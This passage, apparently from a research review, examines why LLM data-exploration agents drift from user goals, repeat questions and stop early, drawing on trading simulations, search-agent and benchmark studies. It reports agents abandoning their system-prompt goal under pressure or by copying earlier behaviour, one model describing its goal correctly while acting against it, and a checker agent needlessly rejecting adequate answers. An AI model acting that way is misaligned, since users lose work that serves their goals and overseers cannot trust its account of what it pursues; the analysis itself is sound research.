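Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the share in a run with pressure. If the share falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drift score is 0.2. Each reported score is an average over 20 random seeds. Negative differences count as zero, so random variation alone would produce a slightly positive average, though probably not one as large as those reported.

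When the system prompt stated the goal plainly, the four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was cutting emissions. The more capable models did no better with the profit goal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.9, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

It isn't clear why the profit goal was easier to dislodge. The messages against it may have been more persuasive, or the models may have favored the environment to begin with. Coding agents show a similar imbalance. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), they abandon instructions that conflict with values such as security and privacy more readily than instructions that support those values, and violations tend to increase as the context grows.

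Arike and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt, in which they told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and ordered it to ignore emissions completely. This prompt significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

However, the baseline runs always used the stronger prompt, so a run with the plain prompt differed from its baseline in both wording and pressure. An agent told only to maximize profit might give some weight to emissions even if nobody pressures it to, especially since one of its tools looks emissions up. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from a loose reading of the goal that the agent had from the first quarter.

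We can infer little about data exploration from the size of these scores, because the help-desk data contains no messages arguing that the manager should care about Dana. The nearest equivalent is a striking result combined with AgentPoirot's instruction to surface anything interesting, which is a much weaker pressure than a stream of complaints from investors. The score is also hard to apply to data exploration, because a stock clearly matches one goal or the other, while a question about who handles hardware incidents might or might not serve the manager's goal.

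### Copying earlier behavior

A second experiment is more relevant because the agent can drift without anyone arguing with it. The overall goal was to cut emissions, but the agent first had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to notice it had reached this target, switch to buying low-emission stocks and sell its shares in polluting companies. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the prompt always stated the goals strongly.

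Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

To find out why a longer first phase led to more drift, Arike and colleagues altered the history that the agent saw:

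| Change to the history | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the first phase with one token (a word or part of a word), repeated to the same length | Much less drift in nearly all cases |
| Replace the agent's own messages with a meaningless sentence | Drift increased with the number of such messages |
| Delete the history but keep the portfolio | Almost no increase in drift after longer first phases |
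| Swap histories between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini drifted less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to make some wrong purchases |

The first result suggests that drift depends more on what the text after the goal contains than on how long that text is. Arike and colleagues attribute this to pattern-matching, where a model tends to continue behavior it sees many examples of in its context, even when its instructions now call for something else.

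The direct evidence for this is fairly weak. The test with meaningless sentences measures how readily a model copies nonsense, and a model that copies it can't use its trading tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score. The models that copied more nonsense also tended to drift more in the original experiment, but each correlation is based on five data points and most were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call this "only suggestive evidence". Most of the differences in the swapping test weren't significant either.

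A model can also describe its goal correctly and still not follow it. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was generally following. After one long run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases, including the switch to cutting emissions, then reported that it was currently selecting investments purely for growth. This suggests that including the user's goal in every prompt, as AgentPoirot does, may not prevent drift.

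AgentPoirot is less exposed to pattern-matching than the trading agent because its follow-up prompt contains only one earlier question and its answer. This is similar to the test in which the researchers deleted the history. But the trading agent could work out its next purchase from the goal and the current portfolio, while AgentPoirot takes the subject of its next question largely from the last one. If that question was about Dana, a short prompt doesn't prevent the next one from being about Dana too. An agent that keeps a full transcript of its analysis in context can use its earlier on-goal questions, but once it has drifted for long enough, it also has many off-goal questions to copy.

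### Inheriting drift from another agent

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones resist the same pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with GPT-4o mini and seven newer configurations, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They ran each experiment with 10 seeds and measured drift at every step:

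$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in matching stocks} - \text{money in opposing stocks}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with 80% of its budget in matching stocks and 20% in opposing ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Unlike the earlier score, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

Over 30 quarters with a profit goal, all seven newer configurations stayed at zero drift apart from minor fluctuations, and only GPT-4o mini drifted. But the system prompt was even more explicit than the stronger one in the earlier study, so this result doesn't show how the newer models would treat a goal stated without that emphasis. A help-desk manager who types a one-sentence request is unlikely to add that the agent must ignore everything else.

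The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues put a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted into each newer model's context, then let that model continue for 10 quarters. The system prompt still contained the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted before, generally moved further from the goal. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

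In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's history included a 32-quarter phase spent on a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. The other models tended to invest new money correctly but keep the old stocks. Some of this may reflect uncertainty about the instructions rather than drift. GPT-5-mini had failed to recover fully when the prompt didn't explicitly cover money already invested, but it recovered once a sentence about this was added.

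Inheritance also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent orders patients in an emergency room, with the goal of putting insured patients first. Most models that took over a drifted queue corrected it, and after the pressure test only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler and less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. If so, inheritance could be a bigger problem in data exploration, where the range of possible next questions is wider. But the two simulations also differed in length and in the values at stake, so the cause is uncertain. The emergency room simulation also used only five seeds.

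A question loop has the same basic structure as the takeover test, since in every round the model continues from text that a model wrote earlier. AgentPoirot's third follow-up question builds on its second, even if the second was a poor choice. The latest question gives the model both a subject and an example of what a question in this analysis looks like. The risk of continuing from questions that have drifted is more obvious in a system that saves money by having a small model write the early questions and a larger one write the later ones. The trading results suggest that a stronger model won't necessarily return to the user's goal.

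Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model continues from its own history. The model maximized profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions, without announcing it, and ran 10 more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently went on maximizing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did the same in most cases, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

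In the edited-prompt test, the goal changed but the behavior didn't, which is the reverse of goal drift. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for a related problem, in which users revise a request partway through and the agent handles the revision badly. The edited-prompt test still shows that a model's record of its own actions can influence its behavior more than the goal as currently written. It doesn't show that a model's own history influences it more than another model's would, because no version of the test used another model's history.

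Researchers could run a similar test for data exploration with little effort. They could give several models the first three questions and answers of the Dana branch, ask each for the next question, and compare the results with those from an equally long branch that stayed on incident categories. If the Dana history led to less relevant questions, they could add the earlier on-goal questions to the prompt to see whether a fuller history helps or hurts.

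### When a subgoal takes over

Pattern-matching explains why an agent keeps doing the same thing. Shen and colleagues' account also covers an agent that does something new at each step. They view any long task as a series of subgoals that serve the overall goal, and they argue that an agent drifts when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate that goal. In the actress example, the search agent completed its subgoal when it found her name, but it kept searching for the same film.

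Their second example is a team of agents in which one checks the others' answers. Shen and colleagues describe the checker repeatedly rejecting answers that were already good enough. The team then had to keep revising, which could turn a success into a failure, so the checker's excessive thoroughness at its own job hurt the team's.

This account explains the Dana branch better than pattern-matching does. Finding out who handles hardware incidents is a reasonable subgoal of explaining the imbalance, but once the agent has the answer, it adopts a new subgoal, explaining Dana's work, instead of returning to the imbalance. In web search, an agent can tell when a subgoal is complete, because it either has the actress's name or doesn't. This is harder in data exploration, where nearly every answer leaves something unexplained. Subgoal displacement is therefore probably at least as common in data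 exploration, although nobody has counted it.

Shen and colleagues measured how often an agent answered correctly when a second model watched it and sent occasional notes. They didn't count drift either. On seven sets of factual questions, the agent's average score rose from 42.7 to 44.5 with an untrained supervisor and to 49.4 with a trained one, which sent about one note per question. So timely corrections could recover some of the points the agent was losing. But a note can also suggest a better search query to an agent that hasn't drifted, so the gain doesn't measure drift. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Shen and colleagues describe as prone to drift.

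A larger study of search agents finds many cases that look like the actress example but suggests another explanation for some of them. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed six agents through 830 difficult questions for which people had marked the documents that contain the answer. After an agent had found the first of these documents, 58% to 74% of its searches turned up no new evidence.

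An agent can't see which documents the annotators marked, though, and may reasonably keep looking for confirmation. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as those that ended in a right one, and in roughly half or more of the wrong-answer runs the agent never found a marked document. Liu, Zhu and colleagues regard much of this extra searching as rational, because the agent still lacked the answer. Several questions in a row about the same subject could likewise mean that a data agent is stuck on a relevant problem but still remembers why it is working on it.

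### Vague requests

The help-desk goal doesn't specify what kind of imbalance the manager means. Wen and colleagues tested how this vagueness affects agents that research a question on the web and write a report. To see what people leave out, they first collected 203 questions that three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of them, the final wording added information. The most common omission was scope, such as a period, place or population, followed by precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

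Wen and colleagues then removed these details from nearly 900 benchmark questions, one type at a time and all together, and gave the original and edited questions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They measured query drift, the difference in meaning between an agent's first and last search queries. Removing all the details significantly increased drift for all three agents. Removing scope alone or technical terms alone significantly increased it only for DR Tulu, and removing preferences alone did not significantly increase it for any agent.

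The increase doesn't show that the agents moved further from what the user needed, or even necessarily that they wandered more. A vaguer request probably leads to a vaguer first query, which is further from a precise last query. There is better evidence of wandering in how the agents changed their queries. With the vaguest requests, all three jumped more often to a different aspect of the topic and less often narrowed their current query. They also used more search terms that came from neither the request nor anything they had retrieved, which suggests that they filled the gaps with their own expectations. An agent with a vague goal and a table could do the same by asking about whatever it expects to matter in help-desk data.

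The reports remained well supported but answered the original questions less well. One question was about using a nebulized drug, tranexamic acid, to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. With everything removed, average scores on the three benchmarks fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark, while citation accuracy didn't change significantly.

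As with Sahu and colleagues' vague goals, some of this loss was unavoidable, because the scoring used details that the agents had never received. An agent can still notice that something is missing, however, and Wen and colleagues checked whether these agents did. These are the results for the vaguest requests, as ranges across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
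|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Stating an assumption didn't make the answers better. In three of the four conditions, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it showed no sign of noticing the problem. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed the problem mainly when the request was hardest to interpret, which would explain the larger loss. A stated assumption is still useful to the reader. If the help-desk report began with "Imbalance here means the number of incidents", a manager who meant staff hours would see the mismatch immediately.

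Some of the agents that showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity might have recognized it if asked. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

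These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.4's higher rate in the other study may reflect some progress, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different.

Su and Cardie also found that models asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included relevant passages from Wikipedia. The passages seemed to make a question look answerable without clarifying what the user meant. A schema might have the same effect on a data agent, because it shows that the table can be used to answer some question about categories, but not which imbalance the manager had in mind. AgentPoirot's loop has no step for asking the user a question, so even a model that noticed the ambiguity would have to pick one meaning or spread its questions over several.

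## Why agents ask the same thing twice

An agent that stays on the user's goal can still waste much of a run by rediscovering the same thing. AgentPoirot's follow-up and selection prompts both have a rule against similar questions, yet on *InsightEval*'s table about IT managers, at least seven of its twelve insights repeated the same finding. Both rules compare questions rather than answers, so they can miss different questions that lead to the same finding.

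### Three kinds of redundancy

Suppose the help-desk agent has found that hardware accounts for 290 of the 500 incidents, and that hardware incidents rose to a peak in December while the other categories stayed flat. It could now repeat itself in three ways (all examples are invented).

An agent may repeat a question by rewording it. For example, after asking "How many incidents fall in each category?", it may ask "How are incidents distributed across categories?" The new chart may look different, but it shows the same counts.

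A question can seem to open a new topic but have the same answer as an earlier one. Suppose only hardware tickets rose, and they peaked in December. If the agent then asks "Which month is busiest for the help desk?", the answer must also be December.

An agent can ask the same thing twice when two branches of its exploration converge. In one branch, it starts with categories, moves to hardware and asks who handles most of the hardware incidents. The answer is Dana, with 170. In another, it starts with workloads, finds that Dana has the most incidents and asks which category most of them belong to. The answer is hardware, with the same 170 incidents.

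A selector that is given only the text of the questions can catch the rewording if the original is on its list. It will probably miss the busiest month, because neither "month" nor "busiest" suggests a question about categories. Whether it could catch the converging branches depends partly on the list, and Sahu and colleagues don't specify whether the previous questions in the selection prompt come from all three branches or only the current one. Even a complete list might not help, since one question is about hardware and the other about Dana. A design that shares findings between branches, like the Insight Agent's graph, would at least give the model the number it had already found.

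The rule can also reject useful questions. "How many of each staff member's incidents fall in each category?" looks a lot like the first question about categories, but it could show whether one person is filing doubtful cases under hardware.

### Measuring how new a question is

Showing the model more of its history may reduce repetition. In *Deep Research*, a survey of web research agents, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame repetitive questions on systems that fail to use earlier queries and the background of the task. But an experiment on text search suggests that too much history can increase repetition.

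Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, gave agents the abstract of a document, such as a Wikipedia article, and had them write queries to find the rest of its passages. To measure repetition, they turned each query into an embedding and compared it with every query from earlier steps:

$$\text{diversity}(q) = 1 - \max_{p \in P} \cos(q, p)$$

Here P is the set of earlier queries. A score near zero means that q nearly repeats at least one of them. The score uses the highest similarity rather than the average because a query that copies one earlier query is a repeat, even if it differs greatly from the others.

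Here is the measure applied to three new help-desk questions, with invented similarities to two earlier ones:

| New question | Similarity to "How many incidents fall in each category?" | Similarity to "Has the monthly number of hardware incidents risen over the year?" | Diversity | Adds anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How are incidents distributed across categories? | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.07 | No |
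| How many of each staff member's incidents fall in each category? | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Which month is busiest for the help desk? | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | No |

The score for a step is the average of its queries' scores, here 0.21. The measure correctly gives the reworded question a low score, but it gives the highest score to the busiest-month question, which adds nothing, and a low score to the only useful question.

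A better embedding wouldn't fix this, because it would still compare only the text of the questions. Whether the busiest-month question is redundant depends on the numbers in the table. If software incidents had surged every June, the same question would have had a new and interesting answer.

Kim and colleagues tracked the diversity of agents' queries with different kinds of memory. When the prompt contained the full history of queries and results, diversity fell sharply over the first three steps and then declined slowly. When it contained only the passages found so far, each listed once, diversity stayed higher. Some of the decline comes from the measure itself, because each new query has more earlier queries it could resemble. But this applies to both kinds of memory, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

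The shorter memory also led to better searches. GPT-oss-20b, for example, found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages with it and 30.2% with the full history. This is surprising because the shorter memory omits the earlier queries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the full history fills the context with redundant text. The model may also copy its old queries when it sees them, as Arike and colleagues suspected of their trading agents. The experiment changed both the length and the content of the memory, so it can't separate these explanations.

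Showing the model earlier questions may still help AgentPoirot. QUIS produced more distinct questions when its prompts included six earlier ones, and AgentPoirot's list of short questions is more like those six than like a full search history.

Kim and colleagues also tested a memory that showed the outline of the article with the missing passages marked. With this memory, GPT-oss-20b found 50.8% of the passages, although average diversity across the models was about the same as with the list of passages alone. Asking new questions was therefore only part of what helped. Seeing what was missing also mattered, but a user's dataset doesn't come with an outline of the insights it contains.

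Another option is to check the result after a step has run. In *SciDataSailor*, Rao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do this with a system that explores collections of scientific data files to produce training examples for other agents. They point out that redundant steps can use up the budget, and their program removes proposed steps that duplicate each other's tools. After a step runs, an LLM judge scores its output, and the program doesn't build on outputs that score too low. The judge also receives the earlier steps, so it could mark down a repeated finding, but it mainly checks whether the evidence is concrete, relevant and free of errors.

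### Why the most likely question keeps coming back

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely option. Similar prompts therefore tend to produce the same obvious questions. Once both help-desk branches have reached Dana's hardware incidents, the model may write nearly the same follow-up questions in each.

The simplest way to get less obvious questions is to raise the model's temperature. Sahu and colleagues tried this with AgentPoirot running on Llama 3 70B. Its score was highest at a temperature of 0.2, then fell and became less stable as the temperature rose. A little randomness may help, but the same model also writes the code, so a high temperature could make the questions more varied and the answers worse.

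*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) randomizes the choice of idea. Its evidence comes from machine-learning research, where an agent proposes a change to a program, tests it and builds on the result. A model asked for its next hypothesis usually returned a small tweak, such as a different learning rate, because that was the most probable continuation.

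The ARTS system uses verbalized sampling, in which the model lists five hypotheses and gives each a probability. A separate program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, because the model tends to pick the first hypothesis on its own list. In one example, from a task on classifying brain recordings, the model gave three hypotheses probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Three independent draws would all select the first hypothesis only 12.5% of the time, whereas always taking the most likely one would select it every time.

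Juneja and colleagues labeled 111 steps by hand and found that 45% of ARTS's steps opened a completely new hypothesis, compared with 3% and 0% for two rival systems. This gap can't be attributed to verbalized sampling alone, because ARTS used OpenAI's o3 to choose hypotheses, while the rivals used Gemini 3 Flash for everything, and ARTS could also inspect the code and logs of earlier experiments. The gap was also much smaller in the number of broad hypothesis types covered. ARTS averaged 4.43 of eight types per run, and one of the rivals averaged 4.05.

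A test that removed only verbalized sampling is better evidence. The system's score fell from 0.809 to 0.506 on the brain-recording task and from 0.887 to 0.614 on a task about reading historical Japanese characters (a score of 1 matches the best human result). The drops are large, but the test covered only two tasks and measured success rather than repetition.

Random draws can also miss the best idea. In one run on a maze task, the model identified three times that the program needed a memory of where it had been, but the draw produced something else each time. If an idea has a 20% chance of being drawn each time it appears, the chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.8³, or 51%.

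A data agent could also pick an irrelevant question when sampling from its candidates. Suppose every list of help-desk candidates includes one question unrelated to categories, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. Over the 12 selections in a default AgentPoirot run, the chance of never picking such a question is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

### Whether variety helps in data exploration

Sahu and colleagues ran the most direct test of variety in data exploration by restricting AgentPoirot to one type of follow-up question. Its insight-level score fell from 0.52 to 0.51, and its summary-level score fell from 0.33 to 0.28. The insight-level drop is well within the variation between runs, since those scores had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 over five runs. The summary-level drop is probably real, since the standard deviations were only 0.01 and 0.03. A measure of word overlap with the annotators'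 text also fell by 0.04 at both levels. The effect is small overall and was measured on a model released in 2024.

The test also provides little evidence about redundancy, because a question's type doesn't determine its content. An agent restricted to descriptive questions could ask about categories, staff, dates and resolution times without repeating itself. An agent free to use every type could still repeat itself by asking which category is largest, why hardware is the largest and whether it will remain so. Sahu and colleagues didn't count repeated answers in either condition.

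### Detecting a search that has stalled

Agents that search for documents have a similar problem, and researchers have tested a way to interrupt it. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven agents through three sets of difficult questions. Within the first several steps, most of the agents had found nearly all the relevant documents they would find. After that, their searches increasingly returned documents they had already seen.

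Soudani and colleagues added a controller, a separate model that reviews each step using four signals:

- **Document novelty:** the share of the latest results that the agent hasn't seen before.
- **Query diversity:** how much the latest query differs from the one before it.
- **Coverage:** how many of the question's requirements the agent has found evidence for, with half credit for partial evidence.
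- **Similarity to the original question:** a safeguard against drift, which matters only when it gets very low.

The controller then lets the agent continue, stops it and requires an answer, or intervenes. When it intervenes, another model call works out why the search is stuck and writes a substantially different query. In one case, an agent made 89 attempts with generic queries to identify an actress who had been prosecuted over a play, and found nothing relevant. With the controller, an intervention suggested looking at Greece under its military dictatorship, and the agent had the answer after 13 steps.

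On BrowseComp-Plus, the only one of the three sets with short answers to check, the controller reduced searches by 14 on average and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Much of the gain came from one agent, Tongyi, whose accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9% while its searches fell from 78 to 34. The other six agents gained about 2 points on average, and one of them got slightly worse.

The controller runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably stronger than the small open models behind five of the agents, so some of those agents' gains may come from the controller's better queries. But the two agents that already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained about 3.5 points each, so a stronger model can't explain all the gains.

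Of the three signals that Soudani and colleagues tested, document novelty was the best at identifying steps that found new relevant documents, and query diversity was the worst. Document novelty has a built-in advantage, because a step can't find a new relevant document without finding a new document. Query diversity compares each query only with the previous one, so it would miss the repetition if an agent alternated between two queries. Still, the result fits the busiest-month example, in which the agent asked a new question and got an answer it already had.

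A data agent would need a different signal, because it doesn't retrieve documents that a program can recognize by ID. Two charts can contain different numbers and support the same finding, so the program would have to judge whether a new answer follows from earlier ones. This judgment is easy to get wrong, as InsightPilot's mistaken example about School A shows.

### What novelty costs

Pushing an agent harder to ask new questions removes repeats, but it can also lead the agent away from the user's goal. The help-desk table's four columns make six pairs, and only three include the category. If every question had to examine a new pair, the agent could ask only three questions involving the category. The rest would have to be about staff and dates, staff and resolution times, or dates and resolution times. A weighted score like Nomad's lets a developer decide how much relevance to give up for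 variety, but it doesn't increase the number of relevant questions.

Some repetition also helps agents check their answers. In one of Soudani and colleagues' failed cases, an agent had essentially found the right film and was running one last search to rule out alternatives. When the search returned nothing new, the controller stopped the agent. This turned a correct run into a wrong one, because the final answer didn't name the film.

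The busiest-month question could also serve as a check, because it is redundant only if the earlier answers are right. If the new code reports June as the busiest month, at least one of the results is wrong, perhaps because the code misread the dates. Repeating the original question word for word would be a weaker check, because at temperature 0 the model would probably write the same faulty code again.

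AgentPoirot uses one of its fifteen questions each time it checks a finding. Confirming the rise in hardware incidents is a reasonable use of a question because the rest of the branch depends on that rise, but confirming the dates of Dana's holiday is not.

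## Why exploration stays shallow or stops early

AgentPoirot always asks fifteen questions, so it can't stop early, but it can easily use all of them on simple descriptions of the data. An agent that decides when to stop may also finish before it reaches anything interesting.

### Rules that favor easy questions

Suppose the help-desk agent has found the rise in hardware incidents and could ask either of these follow-up questions (both invented):

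- How many hardware incidents did each member of staff receive?
- Why did hardware incidents rise while the other categories stayed flat?

The manager would much rather know why the incidents rose, but AgentPoirot's prompts suit the question about staff better at every step. That question has one part and one answer, which fits in a single bar chart and a single sentence. To explain the rise, an analyst would have to check at least whether it was sudden or gradual, and whether it appears in everyone's incidents or only in Dana's. Each check needs its own chart, and the explanation depends on all of them.

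The code prompt also limits charts to 50 points per axis, so the agent can't pass on the individual resolution times for the help desk's 500 incidents. It has to summarize them first, usually as averages, which can hide the cases that would explain a change.

A series of simple questions can still produce a deep analysis. The InsightBench annotators, who also answered each question with one plot, reached their final insights this way. But they had planted those insights themselves, so they knew what to work toward, and they could look back at every earlier result. AgentPoirot's follow-up prompt includes only the latest question and answer, so the model can't see the earlier results.

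Sahu and colleagues describe AgentPoirot's prompts as covering descriptive, diagnostic, predictive and prescriptive insights. However, the standard prompts for writing questions don't mention these types. They are listed only in the prompt for an experiment that restricted the agent to a single type. In a normal run, nothing tells the model to move on from asking what happened to asking why.

The fixed number of rounds also limits depth, because a branch ends after its fourth follow-up question even if the answer to that question is the most promising so far.

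### What agents miss on InsightBench

The scores are consistent with this. Agents scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on descriptive gold insights, lower on diagnostic ones, lower again on prescriptive ones, and lowest on predictive ones. Scores were also lower on the datasets that Sahu and colleagues rated as hard.

Some of this decline probably comes from the scoring. Two analysts who count the same incidents will get the same number, but their forecasts may differ if they use different methods. An agent could therefore ask a sensible predictive question and give a reasonable answer that still matches the gold insight poorly.

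Sahu and colleagues also tested how strong a trend has to be before AgentPoirot finds it. They took a table in which incidents take longer and longer to resolve and varied the slope of the trend from −0.1 to 0.9. They counted the trend as found if the agent scored above 0.5 for that insight. With slopes above 0.1, AgentPoirot found the trend every time with GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, and about half the time with Llama 3 70B. It had particular trouble with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With slopes below 0.1, it never found the trend with any model.

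A slope of 0.1 is a substantial increase. The slope seems to be in days of resolution time per calendar day, because AgentPoirot found that the average rose from 113 hours in January 2023 to 3,151 in June 2024, which fits a slope of about 0.25. Even at 0.05, incidents that took one day to resolve at the start of a year would take about 19 days by the end, which a manager would want to know. The result is more worrying if many of the slopes below 0.1 were above zero, since at zero or less there is no increase to find. Sahu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the agent doesn't report nonexistent trends.

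Newer agents still miss trends. Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran their own agent, DataSTORM, on GPT-5 and examined gold insights that it matched poorly. They found 11 genuine failures to explore, five of which involved trends over time. DataSTORM could ask up to 22 questions per table, so it had more chances than AgentPoirot to find these trends. But five cases can't show that trends are harder to find than other kinds of insight, especially because InsightBench contains many planted trends.

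Agents may miss trends partly because they rarely look at charts. In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) turned InsightBench insights into 200 separate tasks and gave the agent the question for each. Agents that could see only charts did better than agents that could see only text on changes over time, patterns and anomalies, but worse on exact values. When agents could use both, Claude Sonnet 5 drew charts on 98 of the tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on only 2 each. AgentPoirot draws a chart for every question, but the model that writes the answer gets the plotted data as text.

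### When the agent decides when to stop

The most detailed evidence on early stopping comes from DDR-Bench, which Liu, Yu and colleagues published in February 2026. Its agents start with the name of a patient, person or company instead of a user goal, and they choose both their questions and their stopping point. They explore three large databases:

| Database | Contents | Subjects | Tables | Checklist items |
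|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Hospital records | 100 patients | 29 | 774 |
| GLOBEM | Phone and wearable sensor data | 91 people | 6 | 435 |
| 10-K | Financial statements | 100 US companies | 5 | 849 |

In each turn, the agent can run one database query or one piece of Python code, and it sees all its earlier turns. It stops by writing a message that begins with "FINISH:". The system prompt tells it to stop only when it is "absolutely certain" that it can gather no more information.

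The 2,058 checklist items are facts from material the agent can't see. For the hospital and company databases, GPT-5 mini extracted them from doctors' notes and the written parts of annual reports. The sensor database has no such text, so its items come from surveys about how each person's mental health and social life changed. More than 50 experts checked that someone could reasonably infer each fact from the data.

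An agent's score is the share of items that its insights support, again according to GPT-5 mini, whose judgments on a sample agreed closely with people's. Each agent gets one score for the insights it writes after every turn and another for its final report. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | MIMIC, per-turn insights | GLOBEM, per-turn insights | 10-K, per-turn insights | 10-K, final report | Overall average |
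|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 36.1% | 40.1% | 77.6% | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.0% | 38.5% | 60.1% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.0% | 41.6% | 60.3% | 36.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 38.8% | 44.9% | 41.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 21.2% | 30.7% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the only model to average more than 40%. The GLOBEM scores are weak evidence about exploration because each item has only three possible answers (better, worse or about the same). Guessing would get about a third right if the answers were equally common, and no model did much better.

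On the company data, the final reports left out a lot of what the agents had found. Gemini 3 Flash's per-turn insights supported 44.8% of the facts, but its reports supported only 21.2%. Much of the loss happened when the findings were summarized, though a user who read only the report would probably blame shallow exploration.

Newer scores cover only the company database and average the per-turn and final-report results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 61.6%, above the 43.0% and 49.1% for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the original study. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 56.7%, below the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 69.1%. A difference in setup is a more likely explanation than the newer model being that much worse at exploring, since Wang and colleagues gave their agents an interaction budget and DDR-Bench sets no limit.

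To find out why agents missed facts, Liu, Yu and colleagues reviewed 206 misses by hand. They attributed 58% to insufficient exploration. In some of these cases the agent never opened the relevant tables or fields, mainly because it stopped too early. In others it found the right data but didn't look into it further. Among the remaining misses, some agents reported statistics without interpreting them, and some mistook a falling trend for a rising one. Stronger models more often claimed causes that the data didn't support.

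So the instruction to keep going wasn't enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues also measured how likely Qwen models were to write the stopping message after different numbers of turns. The probability rose steadily during the run for the newer Qwen3 models but fluctuated for Qwen2.5. They interpret the steady rise as growing confidence that the model can write a complete report, but it may also just reflect that long conversations are more likely to be near their end. Either way, a high probability of stopping doesn't mean the model has examined the relevant data.

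### Breadth and focus

Liu, Yu and colleagues also recorded which fields (columns) each agent read and how often. Field coverage is the share of the available fields that the agent read at least once:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct fields read}}{\text{fields available}}$$

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the agent spread its reads over those fields. If n is the number of distinct fields it read, and pᵢ is the share of its reads that went to field i, then

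$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

A value of 1 means the agent read every field equally often, and a value near 0 means nearly all its reads went to one field.

For example, suppose two agents each make 40 reads of the help-desk table, which has four columns. One agent reads each column 10 times, so every p is 0.25. The top of the fraction is then 2, and so is log₂ 4, which gives an entropy of 1.0. The other agent reads the resolution times 34 times and the remaining columns twice each, so the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05:

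$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.234 + 3 \times 0.05 \times 4.322}{2} \approx 0.42$$

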